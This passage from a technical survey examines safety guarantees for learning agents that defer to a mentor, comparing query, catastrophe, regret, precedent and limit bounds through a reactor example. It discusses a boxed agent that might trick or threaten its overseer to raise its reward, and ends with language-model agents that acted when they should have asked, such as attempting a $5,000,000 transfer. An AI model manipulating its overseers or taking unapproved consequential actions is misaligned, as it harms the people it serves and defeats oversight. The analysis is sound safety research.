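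Suppose the agent may ask 1,000 times in a million minutes. There are then 31,623 sections, each about 0.003 degrees wide, and at least 30,623 of them never get a query. A wrong dose adds only 0.0008 percentage points of risk on average, but the agent gives about 484,000 wrong doses. With L = 1, it has about a 2% chance of surviving. With 10,000 queries in 100 million minutes, its chance is about 0.0004%. The operator is certain to survive in both cases.

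In a real reactor, the preferred dose does not change every three-thousandths of a degree, and the positive theorems rule out such policies by assuming a policy class of finite VC or Littlestone dimension. In the construction, the states are as smooth as possible, but the VC dimension is f, which grows with T. An operator's policy is much easier to learn if it has a single temperature threshold. If that operator gives the large dose at 60 degrees, the agent can infer that the operator would also give it at every lower temperature.

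The agent needs local generalization to limit the harm from each mistake, as well as a finite dimension to limit the number of mistakes. Without local generalization, a single mistake could be fatal, so making only a few would not be enough to keep the agent safe.

The construction does not affect the Bayesian agents because their priors exclude it. Including it would make their query bounds much larger. The coin tosses allow 2^31,623 different operators. Kosoy's agent would need a hypothesis for each, and its query bound grows faster than N. The imitator would have to give at least one of these operators a prior weight of 2^(−31,623) or less, and its query bound grows as that weight shrinks.

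### Whether asking less is safer

A low query count mainly makes supervision practical. An operator can answer 51 questions a day alongside other work, but not one every minute for two years. A low count can also matter for safety, because the theorems take the quality of the operator's answers as given, and an operator who has answered thousands of routine questions may stop looking at the gauges before answering.

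Rare queries also help some agents in other ways. The imitator's bound on unlikely events depends on queries being rare. The pessimistic agent's precedent guarantee doesn't cover actions the mentor chooses, but Cohen and Hutter point out that this exception matters less as queries become rarer. Kosoy's agent must sometimes act alone to earn more reward than its operator.

However, an operator who hears from the agent less often has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong, and the agent asks least often when its assumptions have had the most time to go out of date. Suppose a supplier changes the catalyst and none of the recorded readings show it. The operator would adjust the dose within a day, but an agent that has stopped asking has no way to find out. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume the operator follows a fixed rule that depends only on what the agent can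 observe.

This risk is smaller for the agent in the 2025 paper than the word "sublinear" suggests, because its query bound compares runs of different planned lengths, not early and late minutes of the same run. With one thermometer and a horizon of a million minutes, the agent makes about 46 random checks a day until the end. Someone reading the log could spot a growing number of disagreements. But when a random check falls in a familiar state, the agent gives its own dose anyway and uses the operator's answer only for training. Random checks make up about nine-tenths of the 35,500 queries in the bound, so most queries would not prevent a bad dose in the minute when the agent asks.

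The query count alone is not evidence of safety, because an agent that never asks and picks every dose at random meets all four kinds of limit on queries. An agent that always asks adds no risk but meets none of these limits. A query bound is informative only alongside a bound on harm for the same agent with the same settings. With one thermometer, the 2025 agent needs at most 35,500 queries, but its excess risk may be as high as 88%. The bucket method from the 2024 appendix may need 100,000 queries but keeps the excess risk to 1%, which is worth the extra 64,500 queries in a plant that can explode.

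## Over what time a guarantee holds: per episode, to a fixed horizon, for life, or in the limit

The bucket method keeps the added risk to 1% over a million minutes. That figure doesn't cover minute 1,000,001, and the whole 1% could fall on the first day. Theorems about agents with mentors cover four different stretches of time:

- Per episode: the run consists of episodes, and the guarantee limits the loss in them, counting each episode from its own start.
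- Fixed horizon: the guarantee limits a total up to step T, for a T that the designers choose in advance.
- Lifetime: one probability bound covers every step the agent will ever take, as in the precedent theorem.
- In the limit: some quantity, such as the agent's shortfall against the mentor, tends to zero, with no bound on how long that takes.

A manager who switches the agent on at midnight will want to know what each of these implies for the first 1,440 minutes:

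| Time scope | Example for the plant | What it implies for the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Per episode | Over K days, the agent loses at most √K days' worth of reward | The agent may lose the whole day |
| Fixed horizon | At most 1% added risk in a million minutes | At most 1% added risk |
| Lifetime | At most a 1% chance that the agent ever sets a given bad precedent | At most a 1% chance |
| In the limit | The agent's value comes to match the operator's | Nothing |

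### Resets, real and nominal

Episodic regret theorems normally rely on a reset before each episode, which costs nothing in a simulator. If each day is an episode, the regret is

Episodic regret = Σ [ V*(sₖ) − V(sₖ) ],

where the sum runs over the days k, and sₖ is the state in which day k begins. V*(sₖ) is the most that any policy could expect to earn that day from there, and V(sₖ) is what the agent's policy can expect to earn.

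If a crew rebuilds the plant every midnight, an explosion loses the agent at most a day's 1,440 rewards. Under a bound of √K lost days in K days, the agent can lose up to 26 of the 694 days in a million minutes, and it can learn from every explosion.

Now suppose that nobody rebuilds the plant and the designers only start a new page in the log at midnight. The agent blows up the plant in the first minute of the first day. On the second day s₂ is a ruin, where both the best policy and the agent earn 0, so the day adds nothing to the regret. After 694 days the total regret is still at most 1,440, although the owner has lost nearly a million rewards. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues group such measures with the assumption that every error is recoverable, because the measures don't account for whether another policy would have led to better states.

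### An agent in a sealed room

Episodes can also be part of a safety design. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) worry that a very capable agent would seek power over people to control its own reward. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a person who reads its messages, types replies and enters rewards. If the person presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. Whatever the person then does outside comes too late to change that episode's reward.

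A separate human mentor takes over from BoMAI for whole episodes. The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it about the world and the mentor, capped at 1. The squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the mentor takes over less and less often. In the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

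The room removes BoMAI's reason to seek power, but BoMAI still has to learn this. As with the laboratory's database, a world-model that predicts the reward the person types can fit the past just as well as one that predicts the number stored in the computer's memory. Under the second model, BoMAI might expect more reward from tricking the person into starting something outside the room that later alters the memory. BoMAI plans with its single most probable model, so the designers have to make sure that it isn't the second one.

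They do this by penalizing memory. A world-model that uses ℓ cells of memory during an episode gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. (This β is unrelated to the pessimistic agent's.) A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate model in which the agent could gain by acting through the outside world needs more memory than the true model. They call the other models benign. Their safety theorem is:

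As β goes to 0, the probability that BoMAI's top model is benign in every episode after some episode i₀ goes to 1.

The theorem puts no limit on i₀. If it is 10,000 and each episode lasts a day, BoMAI could plan with a dangerous model for 27 years without violating the theorem. If one of those early plans worked, good behaviour afterwards would matter little, and the proof would no longer apply, because it assumes nobody has tampered with the computer.

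Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can make only informal claims about this early period. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this, and long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is plausible, but the memory model also predicts zero reward after every door opening so far, so the demonstrations don't rule out the model that the memory penalty was meant to exclude.

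A harsher penalty (a smaller β) makes the eventual guarantee more probable but can also delay it. The proof bounds the expected sum of squared mentor probabilities by a quantity inversely proportional to the true model's prior weight. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, that weight contains a factor of β^1,000. Halving β then multiplies this part of the bound by about 10³⁰⁰, so the bound is of no practical use for estimating how long the mentor will be needed.

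The journal version, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, also counts a program's internal states as memory, since a program could otherwise store information there without penalty. It tests the assumption about memory on ten standard reinforcement learning tasks. For each task, it takes the agents that scored above the median and reports the smallest neural network among them, measured by the width of its widest hidden layer. That width is 8 in a pendulum task with three state variables, and 400 and 1,600 in two walking tasks with 24 variables. This fits the idea that larger environments take more memory to model, but the tasks are unrelated. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be closer to comparing the room with the room plus the world. They don't claim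 to have settled the matter, and they repeat the concession about early behaviour.

Even with a benign model, BoMAI could threaten the person with harm in the outside world unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this a serious concern but not an extreme danger, because the person could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

### An agent that has to try everything

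BoMAI's theorems apply to late episodes, but they describe an agent that the designers would like to have. Asymptotic optimality, by contrast, is a limit that is undesirable in itself. The strong version requires the gap between the best value still attainable and the agent's own value to go to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time go to zero, so a weakly optimal agent may keep giving a bad dose at minutes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever.

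The theorem that such agents end up destroyed or incapacitated rests on what Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma. Take a valve in the plant that nobody has ever opened. A pessimistic agent may leave it shut for ever, because opening it might end all reward. For a strongly optimal agent, the proof uses the opposite fantasy:

1. Suppose the agent opens the valve four times and then never again, although it has endless further chances.
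2. Imagine an environment that is identical to the real plant until the fifth opening. From then on, every reward is 1.
3. The agent never opens the valve a fifth time, so it sees exactly the same things in both environments and acts the same in both.
4. In the imagined environment, a policy that opens the valve has a value of 1. The agent's own value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't vanish.
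5. The gap therefore doesn't go to zero in the imagined environment. But that environment is computable, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

The same argument applies to any number of openings, and to any computable sequence of actions in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, so the agent must try every such sequence infinitely often. If each opening of the valve has at least a 1% chance of destroying the plant, the plant has at most about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 openings and no chance of surviving infinitely many. The agent can avoid this only if the opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, since an advanced agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost much of its other power too.

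Step 4 relies on the "No Heaven" assumption. If the agent already had near-maximal rewards forever, the imagined environment would have nothing better to offer. In the plant, a policy that never spoiled a minute would receive a reward of 1 every minute, which breaks the assumption. The designers could restore it, perhaps unwittingly, by setting the reward for a good minute to 0.9 and never using the top of the scale. The assumption allows occasional rewards of 1, as long as the discounted value doesn't approach 1.

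The destruction theorem is also a statement about the limit, so it doesn't specify when destruction would occur. An agent could copy the operator for the first million minutes, start exploring only then, and still be asymptotically optimal. The theorem shows that designers shouldn't want asymptotic optimality in a world with traps, but they can't use it to predict whether a particular optimal agent will wreck the plant this year.

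An ordinary Bayesian agent, which maximizes its expected reward over all its world-models, can avoid this fate by ceasing to explore. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a safe action that always earns 1/2 and a second action that earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent tries it. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes only the safe action from then on. It may miss higher rewards for the rest of its life, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable given the theorem.

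### Matching the mentor in the end

In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest target, the mentor's performance. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to the mentor. It considers following the mentor for bursts of various lengths, and is more likely to ask when it expects to learn more from a burst. Otherwise, it maximizes its expected reward.

Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can only learn a finite amount, and its probability of asking goes to zero. By then it predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately. If its own policy kept earning less, it would notice and change course. If V stands for the value of a policy, then with probability 1, in the limit

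V(agent, history up to t) − V(mentor, history up to t) ≥ 0.

The limit inferior of this difference is at least 0, so for any positive tolerance, the agent falls short by more than that amount only finitely many times. Cohen and Hutter's Corollary 6 gives the same inequality for the policy that the pessimistic agent follows when it acts alone. Both results require the agent's lists to include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

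Both values start from the agent's own history, so the mentor's value also reflects any damage the agent has already done. An agent that destroyed the plant in the first minute therefore satisfies the inequality at every later step.

The inequality doesn't ensure survival even if the agent gets through its early years intact. An agent could give the same doses as a perfectly safe operator, except that at minute t it gives the fatal dose with probability 1/(1,000,000 + t). For a fixed discount factor, the value it loses by doing this goes to zero as long as the plant stands, and it can lose no more value once the plant is gone, so it satisfies the inequality. But the plant survives T minutes with probability 1,000,000/(1,000,000 + T), which is 50% after two years, 10% after 17 years, and zero in the limit.

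The example shows only that Mentee's theorem permits this behavior; nobody has shown that Mentee behaves this way. Cohen and colleagues say they can't guarantee Mentee's overall safety. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but when it acts on its own, it may generalize badly and enter a trap. The precedent theorem covers part of this risk for the pessimistic agent, but Mentee has no similar guarantee.

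A guarantee in the limit may be close to the strongest that anyone can prove in such general settings. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments, and that nobody knows the strongest kind of optimality an agent can attain there. Evidence about early behaviour therefore has to come from experiments.

Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with three asymptotically optimal agents in a 10 × 10 grid. One used posterior sampling, like Kosoy's agent. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore when the expected information gain is large enough. All the agents planned six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise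 moved at random.

Mentee earned more reward on average over 20 runs than its mentor and each of its three rivals. The rivals explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The researchers report similar results with several other random seeds.

This experiment counts reward from the first step, so unlike the theorem, it provides evidence about early behaviour. But the mentor never entered a trap, and Mentee knew in advance what kinds of things a cell could contain. Its list of possible mentors also included the true one. The result supports leaving exploration to someone who knows the dangers, but it doesn't show how Mentee would perform with a mentor who sometimes makes a fatal mistake, or in a world that Mentee models badly.

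### How a total can shrink when risk only accumulates

A fixed-horizon bound gives a number for the first day and can remain useful when the operator isn't perfect. An operator who takes the same small risk every minute will eventually fail, so a guarantee about the agent's shortfall in the limit is worthless. Plaut and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that their rates still limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

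The total can shrink as T grows because the designers set the familiar distance and the probability of a random check to suit the planned run. For one thermometer, L = 1, and the simplest class of operators (two known rules, so a Littlestone dimension of 1), the 2025 settings are:

| Planned run T | Familiar distance | Chance of a random check per minute | Bound on total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
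| 10,000 minutes (a week) | 1 degree | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 minutes (2 years) | 0.1 degrees | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 100,000,000 minutes (190 years) | 0.01 degrees | 1% | 1% |

On the first day, the agent with the longest plan may add at most 1% to the risk, and the agent with the one-week plan at most 10%.

The bounds don't spread the risk evenly over the run. In the bucket method, half of the possible added risk comes from the first 50 uses of the bucket that contains the operator's threshold. If the temperature hovers around the threshold from the start, the agent can incur nearly all of the added risk in about its first 500 minutes. Dividing the two-year figure by 694 to get a daily risk would therefore badly underestimate the risk on the first day.

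### Restarting with a longer plan

Few owners know on the first day how long they will run a plant. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that standard "doubling" arguments remove the need to know T. The agent starts with a provisional horizon T₀. If the plant is still running when that ends, the agent starts again with a horizon of 2T₀, then 4T₀, and so on. Plaut and colleagues cite the literature for this argument but don't work out the sum for catastrophes, so the calculation that follows is not theirs.

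Write a for 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of readings. For an operator whose rule comes from a class of Littlestone dimension 1, and with L = 1, the phase with horizon T adds at most T^(−a) to the risk. Over all phases, the bounds add up to

T₀^(−a) + (2T₀)^(−a) + (4T₀)^(−a) + … = T₀^(−a) / (1 − 2^(−a)).

The sum converges, but to a fixed multiple of the bound for the opening phase. For T₀ = 1,000,000:

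| Readings, n | Opening phase | Multiplier | All phases, for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 6.3 | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.2 | 92% |
| 3 | 18% | 12.0 | 214% |

The figure for one thermometer rises from 44% in the opening phase to 347% over all phases when we include the theorem's ln T factor for VC classes and again set the hidden constant to 1.

So doubling turns a fixed-horizon bound into a lifetime bound, which is useful when the bound is low enough, but the total added risk no longer goes to zero as the run gets longer. No restart scheme can fix this, because an agent that doesn't know T behaves the same on its first day whether the plant will run for a week or a century. If it adds 0.1% to a perfectly safe operator's risk that day, the 0.1% is still part of the total a century later, so the total could go to zero only if the agent never added any risk.

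The remark about doubling is correct for quantities that may grow with T. For one thermometer, the query bounds for all phases add up to at most about 2.5 times the bound for the latest phase, so queries stay sublinear, as do the learner's mistakes. The remark fails for the most important guarantee in the catastrophe model, that the total added risk is subconstant. An explosion in the first phase also eliminates all later reward. With a lifetime risk of 20%, the agent could lose a fifth of all reward, however long the run, so its average regret need not go to zero.

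The designers can lower the lifetime figure by choosing a larger T₀. To lower it to 1% with one thermometer, they need a T₀ of 156 billion minutes, or about 300,000 years. The plant doesn't have to last that long, since T₀ is only a setting. But with T₀ set that high, the agent would treat a temperature as familiar only if it was within 0.00025 degrees of an earlier one, and it would probably ask about most of the readings on its first day.

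For operators with a finite Littlestone dimension d, a better way to get a lifetime bound from the same theorems is never to restart. The agent makes random checks with a fixed probability p per minute and keeps the familiar distance fixed at ε. A suitable learner makes at most d mistakes that a check catches, so it makes at most d/p mistakes on average in its whole life. Each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total added risk is at most Lεd/p, which does not depend on T.

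Suppose the operator has one of 1,024 possible temperature thresholds, so d = 10, and L = 1. With p = 3% and a familiar distance of 0.003 degrees, the agent makes at most 333 mistakes on average, and they add at most 1% to the risk over its whole life. The operator must answer about 43 random checks a day for as long as the plant runs, plus up to 100,000 questions about unfamiliar temperatures, most of them probably early on. The number of queries now grows in proportion to time, so the agent never becomes self-sufficient in the sense that Plaut and colleagues require. Many plant owners would accept that in exchange for a bound with no time limit.

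This doesn't carry over directly to classes that have only a finite VC dimension. The learner for those classes is built for a particular T, and the bound on its mistakes grows with ln T. The operator must also follow the same rule for as long as the guarantee is supposed to last, which is a much stronger assumption over a lifetime than over two years.

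## Which guarantee implies which

Each of these bounds takes a long proof, and proving one usually doesn't prove the others. A guarantee of avoiding catastrophe can imply a guarantee about earning reward, and vice versa, but both implications need conditions that are easy to overlook.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with the open problem of finding an algorithm that keeps both its regret and its number of queries sublinear in a single run, with irreversible actions and no resets. In their 2025 paper, they solve it with the same agent, the one with the familiarity test. This agent never observes a reward, but under their assumptions it earns nearly as much as the mentor.

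Their result starts from a bound on excess risk. If the excess risk is at most R for every admissible payoff function, then

Regret ≤ (T + 1) · R,

where regret compares the mentor in the mentor's own states with the agent in its own. The proof bounds action-based and state-based regret separately.

A bound of R on excess risk implies the same bound on action-based regret, provided that the reward generalizes locally. A payoff function doesn't have to describe a catastrophe, so the reward can serve as the payoff function. The excess risk is then exactly the action-based regret.

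For state-based regret, picture two identical plants, one run by the operator and one by the agent:

1. Let Dₜ be the largest difference, over all sets X of states, between the chance that the operator's plant is in X at minute t and the chance that the agent's plant is. Both plants start in the same way, so D₁ = 0.
2. If both plants received the operator's doses from minute t onwards, D would not grow. It grows only to the extent that the agent's dose has different effects from the dose the operator would have given in the agent's plant.
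3. For each minute, take the set X for which this makes the most difference, and let that minute's payoff be the probability that the next state lies in X. The growth of D in that minute is then at most the excess risk under this payoff.
4. These payoffs, one per minute, form a single admissible sequence. Their excess risks add up to at most R, so Dₜ never exceeds R.
5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's worse position loses it at most R in expected reward per minute, or T · R over the run.

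Step 4 works only because the model lets the payoff function change from one minute to the next.

The factor T is unavoidable. If an agent has a 1% chance of destroying the plant in the first minute and is otherwise perfect, its excess risk is 1%, but on average it loses almost 10,000 of a million rewards.

Applied to the agent with the familiarity test, the reduction gives Theorem 10 of the 2025 paper:

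Regret = O( L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d ln T + 1/σ) )

This is sublinear even though the state space may be infinite and some mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier regret bound that covers both conditions. They note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces where every mistake can be repaired.

For one thermometer, L = 1, and an operator who follows one of two known rules, the bound is about 31,600 lost rewards in a million minutes. For all temperature thresholds, with the constants from the proof, the excess risk of 88% gives a regret bound of 880,000, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The reduction also works for other algorithms. The bucket method adds at most 1% to the risk, so under the same conditions it loses at most about 10,000 rewards compared with the operator.

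A variant of the theorem drops the assumption that the reward generalizes locally. It bounds the action-based regret by the number of wrong doses, since each wrong dose loses at most one reward in the minute when the agent gives it. In the example with two known rules, this bound is about 32 rewards, negligible compared with the state-based part.

### What the reduction takes for granted

The theorem does not show that an agent that is safe in one particular plant will earn much there, and Plaut and colleagues warn that this is generally false. For example, an agent that shuts the plant down in the first minute and never restarts it will not cause an explosion, but its regret against an operator who earns 0.9 per minute is about 900,000.

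This agent fails the theorem's premise, which requires a bound for all admissible payoff functions. Suppose the payoff is the probability that the plant is running in the next minute. If the operator's doses always keep it running, this payoff generalizes locally, and the agent's excess risk is already 1 after the first minute. The premise is therefore much stronger than safety, because it requires the agent to match the operator, to within R, on everything that could happen next.

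The reduction also requires a stronger form of local generalization. At the temperature where the operator switches between two doses, the doses must be about equally likely to lead to any given set of next states, whereas a bound on explosions required this only for explosions. With L = 1, replacing the small dose with the large one at 80.01 degrees must not change the probability of any set of next readings by more than 0.0002.

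Many real plants would violate this assumption. Suppose the thermometer reads in steps of 0.01 degrees (0.0001 units), and the large dose reliably leads to a higher next reading than the small one. L must then be at least 10,000, which multiplies every bound by 10,000 and makes the figures above vacuous. For the X-ray spots, Plaut and colleagues suggested an encoding that puts the two cases far apart. Doing the same here would require a distance measure that already reflects the operator's threshold, which the agent is supposed to learn. The assumption is more plausible when the process is noisy and the mentor moves between actions with similar effects.

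### From reward to avoiding catastrophe

In the other direction, regret can limit the chance of a trap. Suppose the reward is 1 in every minute outside the trap and 0 inside it, and the mentor never enters. The mentor then earns T, and the agent's regret, R from here on, is the expected number of minutes it spends in the trap. If the agent enters by minute T/2, it spends at least T/2 minutes there, so

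R ≥ (T/2) · P(the agent enters by T/2), and therefore P(the agent enters by T/2) ≤ 2R/T.

With R = T^(3/4) and T = 1,000,000, the bound is 6.3%. It goes to zero as T grows, so sublinear regret makes an early disaster unlikely in long runs.

The regret bound is much weaker near the end of the run. If m minutes remain, the chance that the agent has already entered the trap is at most R/m. With 100,000 minutes left, this limit is 32%. With about 32,000 left, it reaches 100%, so the guarantee doesn't rule out an agent that is certain to blow up the plant in the last 22 days. To keep the limit below 100% for the whole run, the designers would need a regret below 1, because an explosion just before the end loses only one minute's reward.

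They could plan for a longer run than they need. An agent built for 100 million minutes has a regret of at most a million under the same formula, so its chance of destroying the plant in the first million minutes is at most about 1%. However, for the familiarity-test agent with one thermometer, the query bound also grows as T^(3/4), so it allows a million queries, enough to ask the operator in every one of the first million minutes.

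With discounted rewards, the same argument limits the chance of entering the trap by step n to the normalized regret divided by γⁿ. For γ = 0.999999 and a normalized regret of 0.01, this limit is 2.7% after a million minutes, and after five million the argument gives no limit. Kosoy's theorem gives a weaker guarantee at a two-year horizon. In the example with two hypotheses, its regret bound of 0.29 only limits the chance of entering a trap within a million minutes to 79%. The agent's safety test may well keep the chance lower, but the regret bound alone doesn't imply that.

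### Where the derivation breaks

The argument holds only if the agent loses a full reward for every minute in the trap. If it loses a smaller amount g per minute, the bound becomes 2R/(gT). Suppose a leak permanently contaminates the groundwater under the plant, but affects the reward only by reducing the plant's sales by 5%. Then g is 0.05, and the 6.3% bound becomes 126%, which rules nothing out. If sales don't change at all, g is 0, and an agent with zero regret may cause the leak on the first day.

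Zero regret against a mentor also doesn't rule out catastrophe if the mentor is mediocre. Suppose each minute of good product earns a reward of 1, and the mentor is an operator who spoils one minute's product in ten. The operator earns 900,000 in a million minutes. So does an agent that makes perfect product for 900,000 minutes and then blows up the plant. The agent's regret against the operator is zero, although the explosion is certain and comes more than two months before the end. The extra reward it earned by not spoiling product offsets what it lost in the explosion. Measuring regret against the best policy avoids this, because the agent can't build up a surplus over that policy.

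Low regret is not evidence of safety when the mentor is reckless. If the mentor is a plant operator who is certain to destroy the plant within the first hour, no agent can have a regret above 60, even one that destroys the plant in the first minute. The catastrophe bound has the same weakness.

### Few queries and good behaviour in the limit

A bound on queries and a bound on harm don't imply each other, as we saw with the agent that never asks and the agent that always asks.

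Mentor-level value in the limit and asymptotic optimality don't rule out an earlier disaster either, because both are measured from the agent's own history. In their paper on asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues call asymptotic optimality much weaker than sublinear regret, which requires an agent to do as well as it could have done from the beginning.

Sublinear regret doesn't guarantee that the agent's behaviour becomes optimal in the limit. An agent that spoils the product at minutes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a regret of only √T after T minutes, but its value always falls short of the best by the same amount just before each of these minutes. A bound for a fixed horizon T guarantees even less about the limit, since it doesn't restrict what the agent does after minute T.

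### Precedents and catastrophes

The precedent bound comes closer to implying safety. Cohen and Hutter point out that if the mentor won't cause a catastrophe that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. But how much safety this provides depends on the choice of event E. If E is "a dose with at least a 1% chance of causing an explosion", the theorem still allows doses with a 0.9% chance, and a plant that receives a thousand of them has about a 0.01% chance of surviving.

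A running total of risk closes this gap in principle. Let E be "a dose that brings the total risk of all doses to date above 1%", and suppose that the operator's doses carry no risk, even in states that the agent has brought about, so they can't push the total over the limit. If the precedent bound holds for E with probability 1 − δ, the lifetime chance of an explosion is at most δ + 1%. This extends Cohen and Hutter's theorem, but E may be too hard to compute for the theorem to cover.

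The converse fails because the familiarity-test agent's catastrophe bound still holds when the agent gives the large dose at 80.02 degrees, which the operator would never do. A payoff function that counted every departure from the operator's dose as a catastrophe would not generalize locally.

Respecting precedent doesn't imply a good reward, either. If E is "someone switches off the temperature alarm", an agent that leaves the plant idle forever never causes E, but it makes no product. The designers could make this less likely by choosing a β that also covers the event "the plant has stood idle for a week". The pessimistic agent also has a guarantee of mentor-level value, but it holds only in the limit.

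### What imitation implies

The imitator's lifetime limit of α/w is a catastrophe bound for traps that the mentor would never enter, and it requires neither a reward nor a measure of distance.

In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's action probabilities converge to the mentor's, provided the agent never drops the true candidate. For a fixed discount factor, the imitator's value therefore converges to the mentor's value from the same position. This is again a guarantee in the limit, and it does not bound how much value the imitator loses while converging.

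Another of their theorems limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two courses of events over the whole run. This divergence measures how much evidence the imitator's behaviour gives, on average, that the mentor is not in charge. The limit grows as t^(2/3), so the evidence per step goes to zero, but the theorem doesn't imply that the loss of reward per step does too.

Suppose the operator has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the fatal dose in the first minute, and an agent has a 50% chance but otherwise behaves identically. The divergence is about 6.2, however long the run. With five doses, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the theorem's bound is about 11,000 at the first step alone, so this agent is well within it, yet it loses half of all reward on average. The actual imitator would not do this, because as long as it keeps the true candidate, it is at most twice as likely as the operator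 to give any dose. That limit comes from the algorithm's rule for choosing actions, and the bound on the divergence doesn't imply it.

### The guarantees side by side

The last two columns of the table cover each guarantee separately, even when one agent has several. "Rules out" includes outcomes that the guarantee only makes improbable.

| Guarantee | Reference | Time scope | Key assumptions | Rules out | Permits |
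|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound (Kosoy) | Best policy, in its own states | Discounted, with horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Finitely many states and hypotheses, one of them true; a mentor who never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Early traps that destroy reward | Late traps, brief harm, harm that the reward leaves out |
| Catastrophe bound (Plaut and colleagues, 2024 and 2025) | Mentor, in the agent's states | Fixed T | Locally generalizing risk; reliable distances; a mentor with a learnable, fixed rule | A large added risk of any admissible harm | All of the mentor's own accidents |
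| Regret bound for infinite state spaces (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | Mentor, in the mentor's states | Fixed T | As for the catastrophe bound, and every effect of an action must generalize locally | An average reward far below the mentor's | Late traps, brief harm, anything a reckless mentor does |
| Precedent bound (Cohen and Hutter) | Events that have already happened | Lifetime | The true world is on the agent's list; a program can recognize the event cheaply; β is high enough | The agent causing the event for the first time | Repeating the mentor's precedents, leading the mentor into new ones, poor reward |
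| Imitation bound (Cohen and colleagues) | Mentor acting throughout | Lifetime for what the mentor never does, fixed t for the rest | The mentor's policy is on the list; designers can estimate its weight; events don't depend on who acts | Actions the mentor would never take | The mentor's mistakes, and in practice most events that are merely unlikely |
| Mentor-level value (pessimistic agent and Mentee) | Mentor, from the agent's own history | Limit | The true world and the mentor's policy are on the agent's lists | Falling short of the mentor for ever by a fixed margin | Any disaster at any finite time |
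| Asymptotic optimality | Best value still attainable | Limit | The environment is computable | Neglecting a better course of action for ever | The agent's own destruction, which becomes certain if it stays possible and there is "No Heaven" |
| Query bound | None | Fixed T, lifetime or limit | Those of the agent's other theorems | Constant supervision | Any harm at all |

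## What the guarantees say about systems in use

A theorem about an agent that asks for help covers a real system only if the system meets the theorem's assumptions. Each theorem has its own, but in practice four conditions matter most:

- The system notices unfamiliar situations and asks.
- A competent mentor answers in time.
- The true environment, or the mentor's true policy, is among the possibilities that the system considers.
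- The bound is still below 1 at the number of decisions the system will really make, counted across all its copies.

Most of the recent evidence comes from language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions such as sending an email, editing a file or moving money. They don't run the algorithms from these theorems, but many can stop and ask a person, so researchers can use them to test the first two conditions.

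### Noticing the unfamiliar, and asking

The familiarity test needs exact distances between states. Plaut and colleagues compare knowing these distances to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, a program that always recognizes inputs unlike its training data. They call building one "a major open problem".

Even a good detector can leave a large risk. Suppose the plant meets 10,000 unfamiliar states in a run, the agent's own dose would be wrong in a tenth of them, and each wrong dose has a 1% chance of causing an explosion. If the detector misses 1% of the unfamiliar states, the agent gives 10 wrong doses on average, and the chance that they cause an explosion is about 10%. If it misses 22%, the agent gives 220 wrong doses on average, and the chance rises to about 89%.

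Language-model agents come closer to the higher miss rate. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a contradictory record, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks that called for action and 59% of those that called for restraint. They acted anyway in about 22% of the runs that called for restraint, and in most of the other failures they stopped without explaining why. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

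Being good at the tasks didn't make the models more likely to hold back. A model that completed one half of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other. The models were also no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. Seven cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

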